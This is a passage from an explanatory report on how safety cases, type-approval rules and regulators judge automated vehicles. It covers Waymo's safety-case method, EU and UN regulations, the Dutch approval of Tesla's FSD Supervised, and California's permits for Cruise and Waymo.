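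However, the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8 percent is compatible with a true success rate of about 57 to 65 percent, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60 percent requirement. The 57.6 percent near the obstacle could likewise be bad luck. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results give only an average of 15.5 steps, so many missions could have exceeded 20. A reviewer who checked only that each stage had produced its document would miss these problems.

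### How Waymo argues and decides

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has published its approach to safety cases but not the safety case itself. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger gaining access to a car.

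For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and checks what they cover. In one test programme, Waymo stages conflicts caused by other road users, in simulation or on a test track, and compares its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. The system must do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios. The programme doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts, so the company needs other methods for those. For every criterion, Waymo claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it.

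At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods write the safety case. The people responsible for each method check its description, and another reviewer looks for bias. These reviews all take place inside the company. Waymo built the case largely by documenting its existing methods. This helps keep the case accurate, but a hazard that those methods overlook could easily be missing from it too.

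*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for deciding whether to release new software, but does not give their numerical targets. Several concern performance, such as predicted crash rates compared with a human benchmark, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the engineering process, such as whether engineers have completed the safety analyses and dealt with known risks on time.

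The person responsible for each method reports its results to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides, and it can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage, a gradual rollout or fewer miles in a particular city. Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into a single risk figure. One failed criterion seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. The final judgement is therefore partly qualitative, and outsiders cannot reproduce it from the published criteria.

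### The Nimrod and the objections

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the design flaws that caused the fire.

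Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The main objection to safety cases in general is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who makes this criticism. She also warns that companies often write safety cases after finishing the design, and that diagrams in which each claim branches into supporting claims can encourage confirmation bias.

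Waymo responds by adding two columns to its tables of claims and evidence. One states the limitations of each argument, and the other gives counter-arguments and explains why the company rejected the alternatives. This makes the tables' authors consider objections, but they also choose which ones to include, and they will tend to include those that are easiest to reject. In a stronger version, the company would pay a separate team to find pedestrians that the detector misses, and would count each one found as evidence against the claim.

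A second objection is that the developer sets its own pass mark. Waymo's Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The company fixes or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing a bad result but doesn't ensure that they are strict enough. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but they think this should wait until there is more agreement on what to measure.

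Reviewers also depend on what the company shows them. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the Nimrod's hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and the Review found that the company did not disclose how many there were when it presented the work to its customer. Wagner and Carlan complain that regulators of automated vehicles, too, often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk.

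UL 4600 provides for independent assessment, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which supported BAE's work without having read its reports. An assessor needs time, expertise and access to the raw results. For a learned system, it would also help if the assessor brought test pictures the developer has never seen. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong.

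The most promising reply is to use experience on the road to show when the safety argument is wrong. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, each with a threshold beyond which the claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as perception failures, which can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company should investigate and may have to take the fleet off the road.

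For the pedestrian detector, the company could count how often the laser scanner tracks a person-sized moving object that the camera network does not report. If the claim is at most one miss in 10,000 and the fleet meets a million pedestrians in a month, there should be no more than about 100 misses. Two hundred confirmed misses would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the original tests supported it. But the company still chooses the threshold, and it learns of the problem only after the cars have met real pedestrians. It also can't count a miss this way if the scanner fails to register the person too.

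## What must a manufacturer show before approval?

The standards in the previous section are voluntary, and developers mostly judge their own work against them. To sell a car in a country with type approval, a manufacturer must also satisfy a public authority. For emergency braking, a technical service compares the car's impact speeds with a table, so two inspectors who follow the procedure should reach the same verdict.

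Driving as a whole has no such table, so the rules for automated driving require the manufacturer to explain why its system is safe and the authority to judge that explanation. Europe still requires track tests, but passing them is not enough for approval.

UN Regulation 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping, was the first step in this direction. It covers a level 3 feature, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. The original version applied only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. These limits left few situations for the system to handle, so regulators could still write track tests for the main ones, such as another car cutting in. They also required the approval authority to review the manufacturer's hazard analysis. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

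### Europe's rules: scenarios and the safety concept

The European Commission went further in August 2022 with Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers have used it under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year in the EU.

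The assessment begins with traffic scenarios, some of which have exact pass marks. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, this gives the limit of 1.64 seconds mentioned earlier. A bus with standing passengers would throw them over if it braked that hard, so for cut-ins by other vehicles the regulation assumes only 2.4 m/s², and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, it assumes 6 m/s² for the bus too.

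To pass, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town or on a rural road must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the car must slow down by at least 20 km/h before the impact.

The manufacturer may use different parameters if it documents its reasons. It has to work out any further scenarios itself and divides them into normal traffic, critical situations and equipment failures. The regulation explicitly counts missed detections as a hazard that can arise without any fault, so it covers the woman behind the umbrella, whom ISO 26262 leaves out.

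The manufacturer then presents its safety concept, which describes how the design keeps risk acceptable when a component fails and when everything works as built. It must show that the system is no riskier than manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second condition matters because a car could otherwise offset poor driving near cyclists with excellent driving on empty motorways. However, the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria for both conditions, within broad guidance.

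The authority makes "spot checks" of this analysis rather than redoing it. It checks that the argument is understandable and logical, that the manufacturer has implemented it, and that the validation plans are robust and complete. The confidential part stays with the company, where inspectors can read it. The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. The regulation doesn't mention any qualification in machine learning.

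The authority also has testers simulate a fault in individual units and watch how the car reacts. This works well for testing how the car handles a failed camera or power supply. It is much less useful for an end-to-end system, where one network may count as a single unit. Testers can switch that network off, but they cannot simulate an unknown gap in its training.

### Auditing the company

A manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system before it can get a vehicle approved. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer has to show the authority that its staff follow documented processes for design, testing, tracking failures and releasing software. It also needs regular independent internal audits, for instance every two years.

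The authority may check the company again at any time. If it finds major violations that the company doesn't fix immediately, it must withdraw the certificate, and the company may then lose its vehicle approvals. The authority can therefore act against a careless manufacturer before anyone is hurt, which it could hardly do if approval depended only on a test of the car.

But auditors mainly see whether a process exists and whether people follow it. They can confirm that a second team checks the labels on the training images, and may still miss that both teams overlook pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars.

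### Tests, simulators and reports from the road

The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the ODD. On a track, the car must keep its lane for at least five minutes, avoid dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill. On the road, it must deal with junctions, speed limits and roadworks. In another test, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

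The authority selects the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to the test. But the number of runs is small. If a car passed 50 runs (an invented figure), the 3/n rule would show only that it fails in less than 6 percent of such situations. The tests can expose a car that drives badly, but they reveal little about rare failures, for which the authority depends on the manufacturer's own evidence.

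Much of that evidence comes from simulators. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that covers who built and used the simulator, what data they checked it against, and in which situations its results are valid. The manufacturer must also estimate how input errors affect the results and add safety margins to account for them. The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests to check the simulator. Simulations cannot replace the compulsory physical tests.

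After approval, the manufacturer must immediately notify the authorities of any collision that happens with the system engaged if someone needs medical help, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a threshold. It has a month to report other serious events, such as a car driving outside its ODD or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. Every year it must also show that the cars' performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. The authority may discover from these reports that the original argument was wrong, although it relies mostly on data that the manufacturer has collected and processed.

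### What changed in March 2026

The current version of the regulation dates from 24 March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. It mainly adds an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park. The European Commission considered valet parking the first use for which it could lift the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year, and a separate European Union act extends whole-vehicle approval in unlimited numbers to valet parking.

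The annex limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path, a stricter rule than the one for cut-ins on the road. It defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and testers place it in front of the car, for example behind a bend or at the end of a ramp. This is a little circular, because the system's ability helps determine what the testers use. If the system cannot detect a crawling toddler, a test with a larger dummy won't reveal that. The authority can require further tests, so it matters a great deal whether it asks how the manufacturer arrived at the size.

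The Commission also revised several definitions and widened a clause about suppliers. The manufacturer must now arrange for its safety management requirements to cover any organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the driving system, including its own subdivisions.

### The global rules

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle forum hosted by UNECE, a UN commission, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which cover the same subject for countries with and without type approval. They apply to cars, buses and lorries with driving features at level 3 or above. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

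To support its safety case, the manufacturer must test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also fit the cars with data recorders, show that its test environments are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform in service. Most of these requirements resemble those in the European regulation, but there are far fewer fixed scenarios.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement about the regulation. It will treat the regulation as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object by the end of January 2027. The regulation would take effect on the date of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

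Global Technical Regulation 26 follows a different procedure. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why to the forum in writing.

Authorities may have to start applying Regulation 185 before the guidance is finished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) indicates that an official guide could be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a paper in September 2026 listing requirements that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. A second phase of drafting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December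 2026, and the UN group expects at least two rounds of amendments.

### How careful is a competent and careful driver?

Regulation 185 uses the competent and careful human driver as its benchmark only "as a general concept" and doesn't specify how to measure such a driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal that the drafting group discussed in July 2026, would let manufacturers compare the car with a reference driver, check its behaviour, or do both. They would have to explain their choice and account for national differences, but no approach would be presumed better than another.

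Whether a car passes can depend on whether assessors compare it with a model of an attentive driver or look for careful behaviour. Suppose that a child runs out between parked cars, 25 metres ahead of an automated car doing 50 km/h (all figures here are invented). The model driver reacts after one second, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 30 metres to stop, so it hits the child. The automated car reacts in half a second and stops after 23 metres, so it passes the comparison. But a careful person would have slowed down beside the parked cars before any child appeared, so an assessor who looks for careful behaviour might fail the car for driving at 50 km/h there.

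Manufacturers can also build the reference driver from crash statistics, but then they have to decide whose crashes to count. If drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles but cause half of all crashes (again invented figures), the other drivers crash 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, as often per mile as the average. Excluding people who speed would lower that rate further. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to match a competent and careful driver while aiming for quite different crash rates.

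Others object to the standard itself. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents to an earlier consultation supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it. In a later call for evidence, some critics thought it unambitious for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard would not fit the emerging international rules. The government sides with the companies and argues that the standard is already above the level of the average driver.

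The companies are right that "better than careful" is hard to measure, but the example shows that "careful" is hard to measure too. In practice, whoever selects the reference driver sets the standard. A strict authority could set a demanding standard, and a lenient authority could accept nearly anything the manufacturer explains well.

### What the rules require about learning

The European regulation explicitly refers to learning only once, where it says that a manufacturer using "continuous learning algorithms" must document the data processing. The term refers to systems that keep learning while in use, so a network whose weights stay fixed between updates appears to fall outside this requirement. The regulation has no section on training data, labels or retraining.

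Some of its general requirements could still cover these subjects. The manufacturer must show how it arrived at the system's logic during development, and an assessor could take this to include the training process. It must also list every input and describe how each affects the car's behaviour. This is easy for a speed sensor. The manufacturer can also describe a camera's image as a whole, but nobody could usefully describe what each pixel does in an end-to-end system.

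The regulation requires the manufacturer to document the data it used to check the simulator and to show that this data covers the simulated functions. It does not require the same for the pictures used to train the car to recognise pedestrians, although mistakes in those pictures can be just as dangerous.

UNECE's *AI* (2025) records that Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on artificial intelligence in March 2025. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but the two countries wrote that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development ..." Yet the European regulation, which depended on such audits, had by then been in force for more than two years. The two countries also doubted that general AI laws would suit the car industry.

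The forum set up the group to review existing standards and research, write guidance on good practice, and consider whether more work was needed. The group's first-year plan proved too ambitious, and in March 2026 the forum adopted revised terms of reference. The European Commission's representative questioned whether the new terms would still meet the needs of several countries. Sweden supported them but said someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess the use of AI. In October 2026 the group was still hearing basic proposals, including a Dutch one to audit how companies manage AI.

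End-to-end systems are a separate agenda item for the second phase of Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Japanese paper of 2 October 2026 says they respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. The paper also warns that assessors can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, and may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

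The last of these affects the whole system of approval, since a manufacturer that reports a crash is also supposed to fix the problem. The recorder that Europe requires stores events such as the start of emergency braking, with the time, position and software version. An end-to-end car has no separate modules to check, so engineers may know exactly when it failed to brake but not why.

Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Draft proposals from the second phase are due by January 2029. A manufacturer could therefore apply for approval of an end-to-end car well before the UN has agreed on what to ask about it.

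A good argument for leaving learning out of the rules is that regulators who wrote detailed rules for one kind of network might have to start again when developers moved to another. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), from the University of Warwick, the engineer Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the UN rules as technology neutral, with uniform performance requirements. But neutral requirements only help if assessors know what evidence to expect from each technology. They can turn to ISO 26262 for conventional software, but for trained networks they have only ISO/PAS 8800, which is much less specific.

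### Britain, the United States and China

In addition to type approval, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, which means that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and must later assess every year how the self-driving fleet performs against it. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement for consultation in June 2026 and left the details of authorisation to a later consultation. The Act also provides for a regulator that can monitor safety data and enforce compliance, and for independent investigations of incidents.

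In the United States, a company that fits a driverless system to an ordinary car self-certifies that the car's brakes, lights and airbags comply with federal standards. It makes no federal declaration about the automated driving, because no federal standard covers it. If the system later proves defective, NHTSA can seek a recall. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption from standards that assume a driver. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists one such exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox.

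NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and on 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long request for comments on possible chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases and monitoring after deployment. These are the main elements of the UN rules, but companies would be free to ignore the guidance. Congress could make some of these elements compulsory. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports both legislative momentum and a push by the agency to relax existing rules. Bills were still pending when it was published.

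States can demand more than the federal government, which does not require permission in advance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers, so a driverless taxi company in San Francisco needs advance permission from both.

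In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that a Chinese national regulation builds on the draft of Global Technical Regulation 26 and adds more detailed provisions. The added detail could give assessors more definite questions to ask. It could also mean that a safety case prepared for Europe isn't enough for China, though the global rules were meant to reduce such differences.

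### An experiment on public roads

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) offers the most thorough criticism of the European approach. Nobody can fully verify in a laboratory how an automated car will behave in traffic, and Eriksson finds that the regulation copes with this in three ways. It restricts where the car may drive, tests the behaviour of the whole car instead of the workings of its parts, and moves much of the checking to public roads and to the period after sale. In his view, this merges testing with use and makes people on the street subjects in an experiment that never formally ends. He also argues that type approval leaves the uncertainty unresolved, and that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

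The best reply is that nobody could have resolved it beforehand. Confirming a low death rate takes tens of millions of hours of driving, as the calculations on test driving showed, and only a fleet in service can drive that much. An authority that insisted on certainty would never approve a car, and if automated cars are safer than human drivers, people would die as a result. On this view, authorities should keep the experiment small at first, watch it closely and be able to stop it. The European rules partly do this by limiting the ODD, capping registrations and requiring reports.

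Even if this reply is right, approval still begins an experiment, as Eriksson says. The remaining dispute is whether the experiment is fair. Pedestrians can't opt out as passengers can, and the manufacturer that profits from the cars also collects most of the data about them. The cap protects the public but slows the learning, since 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. A well-run experiment also needs a rule for when to stop. The European regulation requires the manufacturer to report serious crashes at once, but it does not set a crash rate at which the authority must suspend the approval.

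## What evidence have authorities actually accepted?

These rules leave so much to an authority's judgement that they can be strict or lenient in practice. A few decisions are public in enough detail to show what persuaded the authority. The earliest of these in Europe concerned a system narrow enough for fixed tests to cover most of what it did.

### A traffic-jam system in Germany

On 2 December 2021 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, the KBA, approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157. Drive Pilot is a level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. The approval covered speeds up to 60 km/h on about 13,000 km of German motorway. The system works only on mapped roads and in clear weather, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026).

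Besides passing the regulation's track tests, Mercedes had to explain how the car stays safe when a part fails or a sensor misses something. Its answer relied heavily on duplication, with cameras, radar and a laser scanner all looking for the same obstacles, and backups for both the steering and the brakes. The car also has a moisture sensor to detect wet roads. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the regulation generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping by itself.

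The KBA announced the approval but did not publish Mercedes's safety analysis or the test results. In December 2024 it approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. The limits that made Drive Pilot easy to test also made it less useful to buyers, and Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026 after weak demand.

### Why Tesla needed an exemption

Tesla's FSD Supervised works in far more places. It steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways, city streets and roundabouts, and the driver may let go of the wheel. But it is only a level 2 driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible throughout. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

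UN Regulation 171 covers systems of this kind, but FSD Supervised does not fully comply with it. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes the main departures. Existing rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways. Tesla's system may also match the speed of surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. Some other requirements assume separate systems for separate functions, but Tesla's is a single end-to-end system.

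In *ADAS L2 developments*, two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explain why end-to-end systems have trouble with the regulation. Engineers sometimes cannot hold these systems to a specific limit, such as a maximum sideways acceleration when changing lanes. Repeatability is also a problem because traditional tests rely on a car doing much the same thing each time.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, provides a way around this. It lets a manufacturer apply for approval of a new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility and describe the technology's effects on safety and the environment, along with measures that protect both at least as well as the existing rules do. It must also present test results that prove that they do. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free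 driving on motorways.

The authority therefore compares the system against the requirements it waives. Tesla had to show that its system was as safe as a driver assistance system that met those requirements, which is much easier to show than that it drives better than a person.

An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other EU countries may recognise it while the European Commission prepares an EU-wide decision, which member states vote on.

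### What Tesla submitted and what RDW tested

Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*. The test programme included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers on board. RDW used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

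RDW also ran its own tests. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The whole assessment took over 18 months. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list the steps RDW follows for such systems: an audit of the company's safety management, a review of the safety concept, a check of the simulator, track tests, and validation on public roads that includes a "driving behaviour exam".

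RDW statistically compared the test cars with recent Teslas without FSD Supervised. This comparison is much fairer than the figures Tesla advertises. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own crashes that set off an airbag with a national rate that included far milder crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Using recent Teslas as the baseline removes most of that problem.

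The comparison doesn't remove differences between drivers. The cars with the system were test vehicles. If trained staff supervised them while ordinary owners drove the others, some of any difference in safety came from the drivers. The two groups may also have driven on different roads. RDW told Reuters that it had "validated, tested and audited" Tesla's data but did not say what the data measured.

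The distance alone limits what the comparison could have found. RDW has not published how many crashes occurred in the 1.8 million km. Suppose there were none. The 3/T rule then puts the crash rate below one per 600,000 km, with 95 percent confidence. Here is how that compares with the American figures for 2013 from the RAND calculations:

| Event | Clean distance needed to show a rate no worse than human drivers' | What 1.8 million clean km would show |
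|---|---|---|
| Death | 443 million km | Less than 246 times the human rate |
| Reported injury | 6.3 million km | Less than 3.5 times the human rate |
| Reported crash | 2.6 million km | Less than 1.4 times the human rate |

So even a perfect record over this distance could not have shown that the car and its driver crash no more often than an average American driver, and it would have shown almost nothing about deaths. Similarly, if the car passed all 1,000 of RDW's test runs, the rule shows only that it fails fewer than 3 in 1,000 runs of that kind.

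The data are enough to measure how often common events happen. An event that happens once every 1,000 km, such as hard braking or a driver taking over, would occur about 1,800 times, which would give its rate to within about 5 percent. RDW could check whether cars with the system brake hard or wander over lane markings more often than cars without it. As with near misses, fewer of these events would not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

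RDW also gets evidence from cars in use. It said that by mid-June 2026 nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define "relevant" or say in its statement how much of that distance the cars drove with the system on. If RDW meant that there were no injuries with the system on, the injury rate would be at most about a quarter of the American one. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that an RDW manager made the narrower claim in November that no relevant incident had required RDW to intervene.

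### The driver as a safety component

All these figures describe a car and its driver together. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management". RDW reasons similarly. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June that this monitoring makes it "at least as safe".

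The car monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. It warns a driver who stops paying attention and eventually locks them out of the system for a while. An authority can therefore approve a network whose failures it cannot predict, provided that the driver catches them.

The crash rate then depends on how often the network makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver catches it. Suppose the network makes one every 1,000 km and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000 (both figures are invented). The car crashes once in a million km. If the driver relaxes after a few months and catches 990 out of 1,000, it crashes ten times as often, although the network hasn't changed. Better software can even lead to more crashes if drivers respond by paying much less attention.

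Traficom doubts whether drivers can always intervene in time. A driver whose hands are in their lap has to find the wheel first, and the wheel may be turning at that moment. At 80 km/h, the car travels another 11 metres in an extra half second. The agency is most concerned about ice, high speed, and overtaking on hilly two-way roads where the cameras can't see far ahead. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. Traficom says drivers have to anticipate the system's mistakes, because the system sometimes reacts faster than a person can. This is hard to do after watching it drive faultlessly for an hour.

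The agency views the system positively overall and says it has often made safer decisions than a human driver. But a system can drive better than people most of the time and still leave the remaining situations to a person who is poorly placed to handle them.

### The dispute over the approval

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for the evidence behind RDW's claim that using the system correctly improves road safety. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, how well the driver monitoring works when the driver is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed drivers' overreliance on the system over weeks and months of use.

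On 31 March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board linked drivers' overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. An 18-month assessment may not help assess this risk, because the risk depends on how long each ordinary driver has used the system, and ordinary European drivers could not use it before the approval.

ETSC also pointed to two open American investigations of FSD, one into cars running red lights and the other into cars failing to warn drivers when glare or dirt obscures the cameras' view. RDW says the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. If so, American results, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about the European version. Reuters reports that a Greek regulator nonetheless cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" when explaining why Greece wanted to approve the system.

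When Reuters revealed that Tesla had sent its advertised statistics to RDW, the agency replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament the same and refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to DutchNews' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

This reply answers the charge that Tesla misled RDW, but it doesn't let anyone else check RDW's conclusion. The agency says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. That is a good reason to withhold a description of the network, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of crashes in 1.8 million km or the definition of a relevant incident. An ETSC spokesman suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify, which would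 also protect most of the secrets.

ETSC also objects to the procedure. If the Commission authorises the exemption, Article 40 of the same law requires it to start adapting the general rules to the new technology. ETSC argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that a closed committee would in effect decide the future of assisted driving in Europe. Traficom expects the adaptation to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could also use the new rules.

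### What changed before the vote

The most effective objection was about speeding. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. Traficom reports two justifications for this margin: the system sometimes misreads the limit, and a car that keeps strictly to it can disrupt faster traffic. In June the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). ETSC argued in September that the function broke UN and EU rules.

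In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. The maximum margin fell to 10 percent and resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany had made its support conditional on the lower margin and a new name. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the driver must also now hold the wheel above 130 km/h and that warnings about inattention come earlier.

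About a dozen EU countries had accepted the system by early December 2026. A committee of member states may vote on it on 15 December. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, previously among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that the Commission still considered further technical changes necessary, and that the national approvals would lapse after six months if the proposal failed.

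For the time being, RDW requires monthly reports, while European law requires one a year. This is the main condition that RDW itself has added.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has had to decide whether to allow cars with nobody at the wheel, relied much more on companies' own certifications. To test without a driver, a company had to describe the ODD, certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions similar to that ODD, and have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. It also needed a communication link to the car, trained remote operators, and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the vehicle.

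For commercial use, the company also had to certify that, based on its own tests, it was satisfied the cars were safe for public roads. It submitted a summary of those tests, including the miles driven and the collisions. The rules did not require a state-run driving test or set a maximum crash rate.

The DMV controlled the risk mainly by limiting how the cars could operate. In September 2021 it gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, a permit for driverless service in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph. Waymo's permit, issued the same day, allowed up to 65 mph in a larger area but required a safety driver. The DMV later extended it to driverless cars.

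The Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether driverless cars may carry paying passengers, asked for a passenger safety plan and regular data reports. In August 2023 it voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

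### What Cruise did not show

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety feature, but here it caused further injuries because the software had lost track of the person the car had just hit. A list of test scenarios could include many pedestrian collisions and still omit this one.

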